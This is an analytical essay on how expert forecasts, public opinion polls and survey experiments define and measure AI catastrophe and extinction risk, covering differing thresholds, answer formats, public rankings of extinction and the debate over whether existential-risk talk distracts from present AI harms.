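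The skeptics did not find their own figures reassuring. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought the right policy response would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. If that is right, some of the disagreement that remains after everyone uses the same definition has little bearing on what governments should do.

### One panel, two thresholds

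The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer questions. The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered AI disasters of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives all three groups' medians for the smaller disaster, but only the experts' median for the larger one.

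| Outcome | By | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity, if AI progress by 2030 is slow | 2050 | 1% | Not given | Not given |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 2050 | 5% | Not given | Not given |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity, if AI progress by 2030 is slow | 2100 | 2% | Not given | Not given |
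| AI kills more than 10% of humanity, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 2100 | 10% | Not given | Not given |

The same experts would therefore put the chance of an "AI catastrophe" by 2050 at 62% or at 1–5%, depending on what the phrase means. The 62% is for the smaller event, whose definition uses almost the same number of deaths as California's SB 53. Forecasters most often expected that event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

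Superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than experts did, whereas in 2022 they had been much less worried than experts about the two larger disasters. AI also changed a lot between the two studies, so the severity of the event may not be the only reason for the reversal. Whatever the reason, it would be wrong to describe superforecasters as people who think AI is safe. The institute had already reported in *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the two groups' predictions differed little, and that where they did differ, experts tended to expect faster AI progress.

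Different expectations about AI progress can by themselves produce a large gap between forecasts. When the outcome was defined as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' median probability was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by almost the same factor on a nearly identical question. Two people who agree on every definition could therefore easily differ that much, though this doesn't prove that views on progress caused the gap in the tournament.

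Defining a catastrophe by its death toll also leaves unclear what it means for AI to *cause* those deaths. If progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. Some experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated wars and pandemics as separate risks.

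The same issue came up in the 2023 project. In its question about the deaths of 60% of humanity, a disaster counted as AI-caused if it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. One skeptic gave this a 1.5% chance, reasoning that almost any disaster that large, short of an asteroid strike, would by then involve AI in some important way. The same person gave existential catastrophe a 0.2% chance. A forecaster who expected the same future but counted only disasters started by AI systems might have given a much lower figure than 1.5%.

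### How "or" lowers the threshold

The highest recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which defined "catastrophic" in three ways at once. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

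The study defined harm as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. They gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest chance, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%.

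A harm needs to meet only one of the three conditions to count as catastrophic, so catastrophic harm must be at least as probable as the most likely one. Suppose an expert gives a certain risk a 1% chance of killing a million people, an 8% chance of costing $100 billion and a 6% chance of causing intangible damage on that scale. The expert should then give catastrophic harm a probability between 8% and 15%, depending on how much these outcomes overlap. Anyone who reads that figure as the chance of a million deaths will overestimate that chance by a factor of 8 to 15.

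Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the three probabilities separately, so the split is unknown, but deaths seem to play a small part for many of the risks. Five risks stayed above 10% even when experts assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures, and three of them were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. In the quoted explanations for these three, experts cite energy use, lost jobs and entrenched advantages, and do not mention mass death.

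The financial threshold is also fairly low. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, which would come to about $105 billion over five years at that rate. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, but the comparison shows that many ordinary frauds could together push a type of harm past the threshold if experts counted losses cumulatively.

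Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of deaths shows how closely the two conditions match. The ratio is $100,000 per death in the Delphi study, $20 million per casualty in SB 53, and $2 billion per death in LEAP's question about the smaller event. The financial condition is thus much easier to meet than the death condition in the Delphi study, while the reverse is true in LEAP's question. Both define their outcome as a number of deaths "or" $100 billion, but the Delphi study requires 20,000 times as many deaths.

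The intangible condition may instead set a high bar. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The same label can therefore cover a low bar for financial loss and a high bar for political harm, which makes it hard to compare risks even within the study.

The wording doesn't fully explain the high figures. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62%, that implies roughly a 16% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave several individual types of risk a higher chance than that, with a threshold of a million deaths. The intangible condition could account for some of the difference. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried people can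 pull upward, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that put the chance of 800 million deaths by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. They attribute the tournaments' lower figures to their stricter definition. They also warn against treating the 18 risks as separate chances of disaster, since one event could belong to several of them.

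### What opposing experts argue about

Forecasts show how far apart people are, but give only indirect evidence of why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each speaker's argument into premises and sort these into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction and other existential risks, and to identify the premises on which the two sides contradicted each other.

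Of 9,182 such pairs, the models classified 82% as directly conflicting. Koçak and colleagues separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if another were settled. Disagreements about causes made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. That leaves about 4% for definitions, slightly less than their share of the premises.

Their example pairs LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable. Even if they agreed on a definition of "existential risk", they would still disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AI systems could contain a failure before it became irreversible.

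The 4% could still be too low. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, and the models had to infer them. If two guests mean different things by "catastrophe" without saying so, and one says it is likely while the other says it isn't, a model could easily classify their dispute as one about forecasts. Even the example has some of this problem. LeCun concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but someone could accept both conclusions.

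The method can detect disputes about meaning in at least some cases. In arguments about AI companions, definitions and values played a larger part, because speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine counts as genuine human connection. That sample was small, though, and the excess over chance was not statistically significant. Podcast guests have hours to explain themselves, so the 4% is weak evidence about arguments on social media or in headlines, where people have no room to explain what they mean.

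### Five percent or one in 15 million

All these studies depend on people being able to estimate the probability of a very unlikely event, and the format of the answer can matter far more than the definition. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%, close to the tournament experts' 6% and well above the superforecasters' 1%. Ezra Karger of the institute also gave these figures in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

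In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million:

5% × 15,000,000 = 750,000

The first answer was 750,000 times as high as the second. With eight billion people alive, the first implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. No two definitions of extinction differ by nearly this much. By comparison, naming loss of control as the cause only doubled the median in AI Impacts' survey.

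The follow-up introduced the odds format and the examples together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. We also don't know which answer is closer to what people believed. Someone who writes 5% may only mean "unlikely, but possible", since few people think of 0.00001% as an available answer. But the examples of lightning strikes and other rare accidents may have led people who had no estimate of their own to give odds in the millions.

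An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the format probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The tournament results give this some support. Superforecasters put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so answering in percentages didn't stop them from using very small numbers.

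Even practiced forecasters' estimates of very small probabilities are unstable. One skeptic in the 2023 project raised a forecast from 0.000001% to 0.0001% in two tenfold steps, and admitted having "very little in the way of logic" for the second. Such changes hardly affect a group's median, but they can make the ratio between two individuals' forecasts almost meaningless.

The format effect is a reason for caution about the 5% median in AI Impacts' survey, which also asked for percentages. AI researchers know more about probability than most college graduates, but few of those who answered had thought much about AI risk, so some may have chosen 5% for the same reason as the graduates. The format could also explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament, if experts were more reluctant to go below 1%. The institute could test this by giving both groups the same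 question about AI extinction in each format, with and without the examples.

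## Opinion polls and studies of how people rank catastrophes

In most opinion polls on AI, people rate how concerned they are about an outcome, or how likely it seems, instead of giving a probability. Pollsters then report the share who chose one of the top two answers. By that measure, about half of Americans fear that AI will end humanity. How to interpret this figure depends on the outcome named in the question, and on whether people who answer "concerned" or "likely" are thinking of literal extinction.

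### From "the end of the human race" to "harmful consequences"

YouGov, a polling company, has been asking Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In the first survey, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. Earlier questions in that survey had mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people, so YouGov repeated the poll later that month without those questions. Again, 46% were concerned. In November, the figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023).

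The table compares this question with others. All the samples are American, but the dates and pollsters differ as well as the words.

| Outcome in the question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes "the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% concerned |
| "A technology" causes the end of the human race on Earth | YouGov, early 2026 | 41% concerned |
| AI destroys humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% think it likely |
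| Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| AI does more harm than good in people's daily lives | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 53% expect this |
| "Harmful consequences of AI" | GovAI, 2018 | 45% average likelihood |

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone can worry that AI *could potentially threaten* human survival without worrying much that it *will* end the human race, so the two figures don't show that concern about extinction rose from 46% to 73% in three years.

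A fairer comparison uses two polls from the same month. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Unless moderates were far more worried than either group, the overall figure must have been well below 73%. The milder wording probably explains part of the gap, but the pollsters' methods may also contribute. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival, while about 14% of YouGov's gave no opinion on technology ending the human race.

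Changes over time are easier to interpret when the question stays the same. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, so concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly moved among conservatives. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-run data on AI is rare.

The oldest result in the table, 45%, is an average estimate of likelihood, not the share of people who were worried. GovAI, a research group, asked Americans to estimate the likelihood of 15 global risks. One of these, "harmful consequences of AI", could include anything from unfair hiring software to extinction, yet it tied for the lowest likelihood on the list. Its expected impact was the second lowest, just above that of failing to address climate change. Americans in 2018 apparently associated the phrase with fairly modest harms.

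In September 2026, news outlets described what appears to be a single poll in very different terms. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports in its summary that about two-thirds of respondents warn of "moderate risk". Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), refers to fear rather than perceived risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributed the finding to a Politico poll. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified, and none of the headlines gives the question respondents were asked.

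### More concern about the causes than about extinction

In its second survey of April 2023, YouGov first asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine specific causes. The share who were concerned was 66% for nuclear weapons, 66% for world war, 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI, 42% for an act of God, 37% for an asteroid, 31% for a worldwide inability to have children and 25% for an alien invasion.

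Taken literally, these answers are incoherent. If nuclear weapons killed everyone, the human race would have ended, so anyone concerned about the first should be concerned about the second. Only 17% of respondents were unconcerned about all nine causes, which means that 83% were concerned about at least one. The share who contradicted themselves must therefore be at least

83% − 43% = 40%

Unlike in Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment and AI Impacts' survey, the same people answered both questions.

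YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, the error that Tversky and Kahneman studied, but there are more charitable explanations. The general question came first, so the list of causes may have changed some people's minds. People's concern can also depend on how bad an outcome would be and how vividly they picture it, as well as how likely they think it is, and most people have seen many more images of nuclear war than of an abstract end of humanity.

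Respondents may also have answered a looser question than the one YouGov asked. Someone worried about nuclear war may say yes to a question about it ending the human race without considering whether anyone would survive. The answers about likelihood fit this explanation. 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within 1,000 years. The vagueness of "concern" can't explain that gap, because both questions asked about likelihood. However, some people may have been thinking of dates more than 1,000 years away, and 19% were unsure about the 1,000-year question.

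AI's rank on the list, fifth of nine, is more informative than the 46% figure. A quarter of respondents were also concerned about aliens ending the human race, so 46% is less remarkable than it sounds on its own.

Other changes in wording have made little difference. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online survey of 395 Americans in 2018, some people estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that they would "be wiped out". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. GovAI also found that people agreed equally strongly that the technology needs to be managed carefully, whether the statement was about "AI", "robots" or both. In YouGov's second survey, support for a six-month pause in some AI development was 57% with a plain question, 61% when the question mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' case.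 Naming a cause of extinction seems to affect answers more than choosing between near-synonyms.

### What people list without prompting

Another method is to let people name the dangers themselves. Between July 31 and August 2, 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 58% of British adults would mention climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Only 9% would mention AI, compared with 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

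These figures show which causes of extinction people named, not how many people expect each one. Even someone who considers extinction this century almost impossible was asked for three causes. The 58% for climate change does show that many British people think of it when they read the word "extinction", even though experts dispute whether climate change could kill everyone.

More people named AI when they could choose it from a list. Rethink Priorities compares its results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people could pick up to three causes. In that poll, 17% chose AI, almost twice the share in the British study. The other leading answers mostly had lower shares in the YouGov poll, with climate change at 38% and pandemics at 29%. One reason is that YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the British study listed three. That should have lowered AI's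 share too. To explain why it was higher, Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may feel silly bringing it up.

The results may also be out of date for AI. YouGov's September 2026 headline, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggests that more people might now list it. The leading fears seem more stable. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked 1,128 American citizens to choose from a list, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

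### Do people mean literal extinction?

Few researchers have asked people directly how they understand these words. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked participants what they had assumed when answering questions about extinction. Most had pictured a catastrophe that involved great suffering and killed all living humans. They were roughly evenly split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. Coleman and colleagues also cite a 2022 working paper by Martínez and Winter on the ordinary meaning of "existential risk".

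So people seem to take "extinction" literally when a survey focuses on it, but this doesn't show how they read "destroy humanity" in a general poll about technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people in public debate use the similar phrase "eliminate humanity" to mean not only extinction but also mass deaths, the collapse of states and a permanent loss of human control.

The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 gives a reason for doubt. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of its 1,770 respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central (2025) reported that 61% also thought it likely that AI would *never* surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 24% considered both uncontrollable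 AI and AI that never surpasses humans likely:

63% + 61% − 100% = 24%

These views don't strictly conflict, since a system could escape control without being smarter than people, and someone can find two incompatible futures "somewhat likely". Still, many respondents were probably expressing general unease about AI rather than making three separate forecasts.

Surveys that ask for percentages give a different impression. Coleman and colleagues' 2024 survey told respondents that extinction meant "no human being will ever live anymore". The median American estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause within 100 years was 5%. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* found the same median for the same period. These medians are hard to reconcile with a majority who think AI alone is likely to destroy humanity. Growing concern about AI may explain part of the gap, but "somewhat likely" may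 also mean much less than 50% to many people, and "destroy humanity" may mean less than extinction.

People's estimates of extinction risk are also unreliable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes earlier surveys by the researcher Spencer Greenberg in which two groups of over 200 people answered an identically worded question about extinction within 50 years. One group's median was 1% and the other's was 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference. Because answers to the same question can vary this much, a gap between two polls with different wording isn't good evidence that people understood the words differently. In the 2018 survey itself, people reported high confidence in their estimates, yet 49 of them commented that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

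### How much worse is extinction than near-extinction?

Confusing extinction with a smaller catastrophe matters most to people who think extinction is far worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment to bring this out, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned it into a survey. Participants ranked three outcomes:

- (A) no catastrophe,
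- (B) a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and
- (C) a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone.

Most participants ranked A best and C worst. They then said whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the difference between B and C as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers gave randomly chosen groups different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from B but would have no future after C. In the fourth, they told participants that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

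The table shows how many of those asked the second question found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
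| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the lost future. The sterilization version supports this in Britain, where removing the deaths doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, but in the United States the increase was not statistically significant. The reminder had a clear effect in both countries, but it was a strong hint, since participants read in bold type that they should consider "the long-term consequences". Even then, half of the British group and most of the American group did not find extinction uniquely bad.

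The original version also left out whether humanity recovers after losing 80% of its people. Someone who expected the survivors to die out or never rebuild could care a great deal about the future and still see little difference between B and C. The reminder included the possibility of recovery, so it may have corrected a factual assumption as well as drawn attention to future generations. A version that mentioned recovery but not the long-term consequences could separate the two effects.

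"Uniquely bad" is also a demanding standard. If A has a badness of 0, the second difference is greater only when

C − B > B, which means C > 2B

A person who thinks extinction is 1.9 times as bad as losing 80% of humanity would therefore count as not finding extinction uniquely bad. If only deaths mattered, extinction would be 1.25 times as bad (100% / 80%). The study shows that most people put the ratio below two by default, but not that they see no difference between the two outcomes.

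People who work on existential risk, by contrast, treat the distinction between a global catastrophe and an existential one as fundamental, and 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. A specialist and a member of the public could agree on what "extinction" means and how likely it is, and still disagree about how much more it matters than a disaster with survivors, a disagreement that clearer terms would reveal but not settle.

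### Where people rank preventing extinction

In a 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that governments and society should make preventing human extinction their "very highest priority". But when the researchers asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues in 2024, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The 2022 question mentioned no alternatives, so people could agree with it without weighing extinction against other issues. People also disagreed more about the rank of extinction than about that of any other issue. Some put it near the top and others put it last, which the average doesn't show.

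The participants ranked extinction low even though they thought it was possible. The median American in the 2022 survey gave it a 5% chance this century, but said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In China, where 143 people took part, the medians were 15% and 40%. A 30% chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, without counting future generations.

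Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these judgments. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The median chance of extinction at which people would make preventing it the top priority was 9.5% in this group, compared with 20% in the other. But considering the city first did not significantly change how people divided resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value left priorities unchanged.

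Comparing the two experiments suggests that an explicit description might matter more. In the first, the question about resources described extinction as "the entire human population being killed", and the control group averaged 0.54 on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer other issues) to +3 (strongly prefer preventing extinction). The second experiment's question gave examples of causes but no such description, and its control group averaged −0.68. This is only weak evidence, because participants in the first experiment had also just read a scenario in which everyone dies, and Coleman and colleagues did not randomly assign people between experiments. Testing the effect would require randomly assigning half of a single sample to each wording.

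### What this means for priorities

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programs. The first would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity by two percentage points, and the second would lower the chance of extinction by one. The second is the better choice only if extinction is more than twice as bad as the other catastrophe. Without prompting, most specialists in existential risk would think it is, but most of the public would not. In Britain, a reminder about the long-term future would split the public about evenly.

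Someone who counts only deaths can still have reason to pay a lot of attention to extinction. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 12% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, which leaves about 9% for disasters that kill more than a tenth but leave survivors. With a population of eight billion, the 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths. The smaller disasters add at least 72 million, and their total would exceed that of extinction if they killed more than a third of humanity on average.

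The distinction between saving lives and protecting humanity's future matters most for measures that would help only after a disaster had begun. A well-stocked refuge might keep 10,000 people alive through a pandemic that killed everyone else. That is about one person in 800,000, so if the goal is to save as many lives as possible, the money would almost certainly do more good in hospitals. But if those 10,000 people could rebuild civilization, the refuge would save humanity's future. A government that promises only to reduce "catastrophic risk" hasn't told voters which goal it has.

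## Experiments that change how AI risk is described

Some critics would object to talk of AI causing human extinction even if everyone defined the terms clearly. They think it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines, the editors of *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that such talk is a lobbying tactic, and that companies used it during negotiations over the EU's AI Act to make current dangers seem smaller and to portray themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

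The argument continued in September 2026, when some people dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction as "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If the critics are right, alarming words misdirect priorities, and better definitions wouldn't fix that.

### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from several critics' remarks. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

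- it increases hype about AI and investment in it,
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation,
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and
- political leaders concentrate on laws about AI systems that don't exist yet.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

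Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. They accept that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were too, usually while playing down dangers, so AI executives probably owe their influence to money and power. AlgorithmWatch starts from a similar observation about the nuclear industry but concludes that AI companies have found a new trick, so the comparison with other industries doesn't settle the matter.

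There is also evidence that companies worry about present harms and don't always want to publicize future ones. Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now because California, New York and Illinois have all since passed laws on catastrophic AI risk. But a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm, and these laws have low thresholds that include incidents far short of extinction.

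The objection to the second premise is that attention isn't always zero-sum. A rule that requires independent audits, for example, could help prevent both discrimination and loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures do compete. Removing biased and toxic text from training data may reduce present harms while doing little about existential risk.

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, partly because interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown since talk of extinction became common. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The trend in interest is weaker evidence than it seems, because interest might have grown even more without the talk of extinction. An experiment can compare the two cases, at least for individuals, by showing warnings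 about catastrophe to some people and not to others.

### Catastrophe headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through an online panel, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

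Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome occurring within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it occurred. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

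| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
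| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the last seven effects should have been negative. Six were positive, though mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This is some sign of distraction, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40 and so excludes a drop as large as Study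 2's.

The headlines also raised fear of catastrophe only modestly, by 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 6% of the scale's range. Five headlines that increase one worry so little are unlikely to displace another, and people who read about AI every day for months might react differently.

In every group, participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. Yet they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd if they took the existential outcomes to include the end of humanity. The ceiling of the ten-point scale may hide part of the difference. Many people may also not see extinction as uniquely bad, as Schubert and colleagues found.

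Encouragingly, people's answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so participants didn't treat all bad news about AI as one thing. Hoes and Gilardi are less strict about their own terms, describing the same headlines as showing "existential" and "catastrophic" risks.

### What the headlines could not test

The four effects in Swoboda and colleagues' first premise concern investors, executives, companies and politicians, not what ordinary people worry about. Hoes and Gilardi therefore give good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, but almost no evidence against the version that critics make most often. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, likewise says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agenda-setting,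 funding and regulation.

Institutions face harder trade-offs than survey respondents do. A respondent can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on extinction research can't spend the same million on the problem of biased hiring software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

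Researchers could test the institutional version by randomly giving editors, grant officers or legislative staff a briefing on either extinction or an unrelated subject, then asking them to divide a fixed budget or number of pages. Recruiting participants would be hard. An easier alternative is to count the hearings, articles and grants on present harms before and after bursts of news about extinction, although other events in the same months could also explain any change.

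### Which messages move people to act

Campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction fails to move anyone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs came first on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

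The method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. With 60 places to fill and 18 messages, a respondent saw each message about three times:

(15 × 4) / 18 ≈ 3.3

A message's score rises when people pick it as most compelling and falls when they pick it as least compelling. A score of zero means the two happened about equally often.

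This method is good for ranking messages, because respondents can't call all of them important. But it can't show whether any message works. Suppose the best message would persuade 40% of people to sign a petition. If everyone agreed on the order, the ranking would be the same whether the worst message persuaded 30% or 3%. So Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond their data when they call existential risk messages "ineffective". They also didn't observe anyone signing anything. In their focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

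Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Existential risk might have had a similar problem, or it might have done badly however the messages were worded. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, though such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. This suggests that mass death as such doesn't put the public off, and that people may respond better to a danger they can picture.

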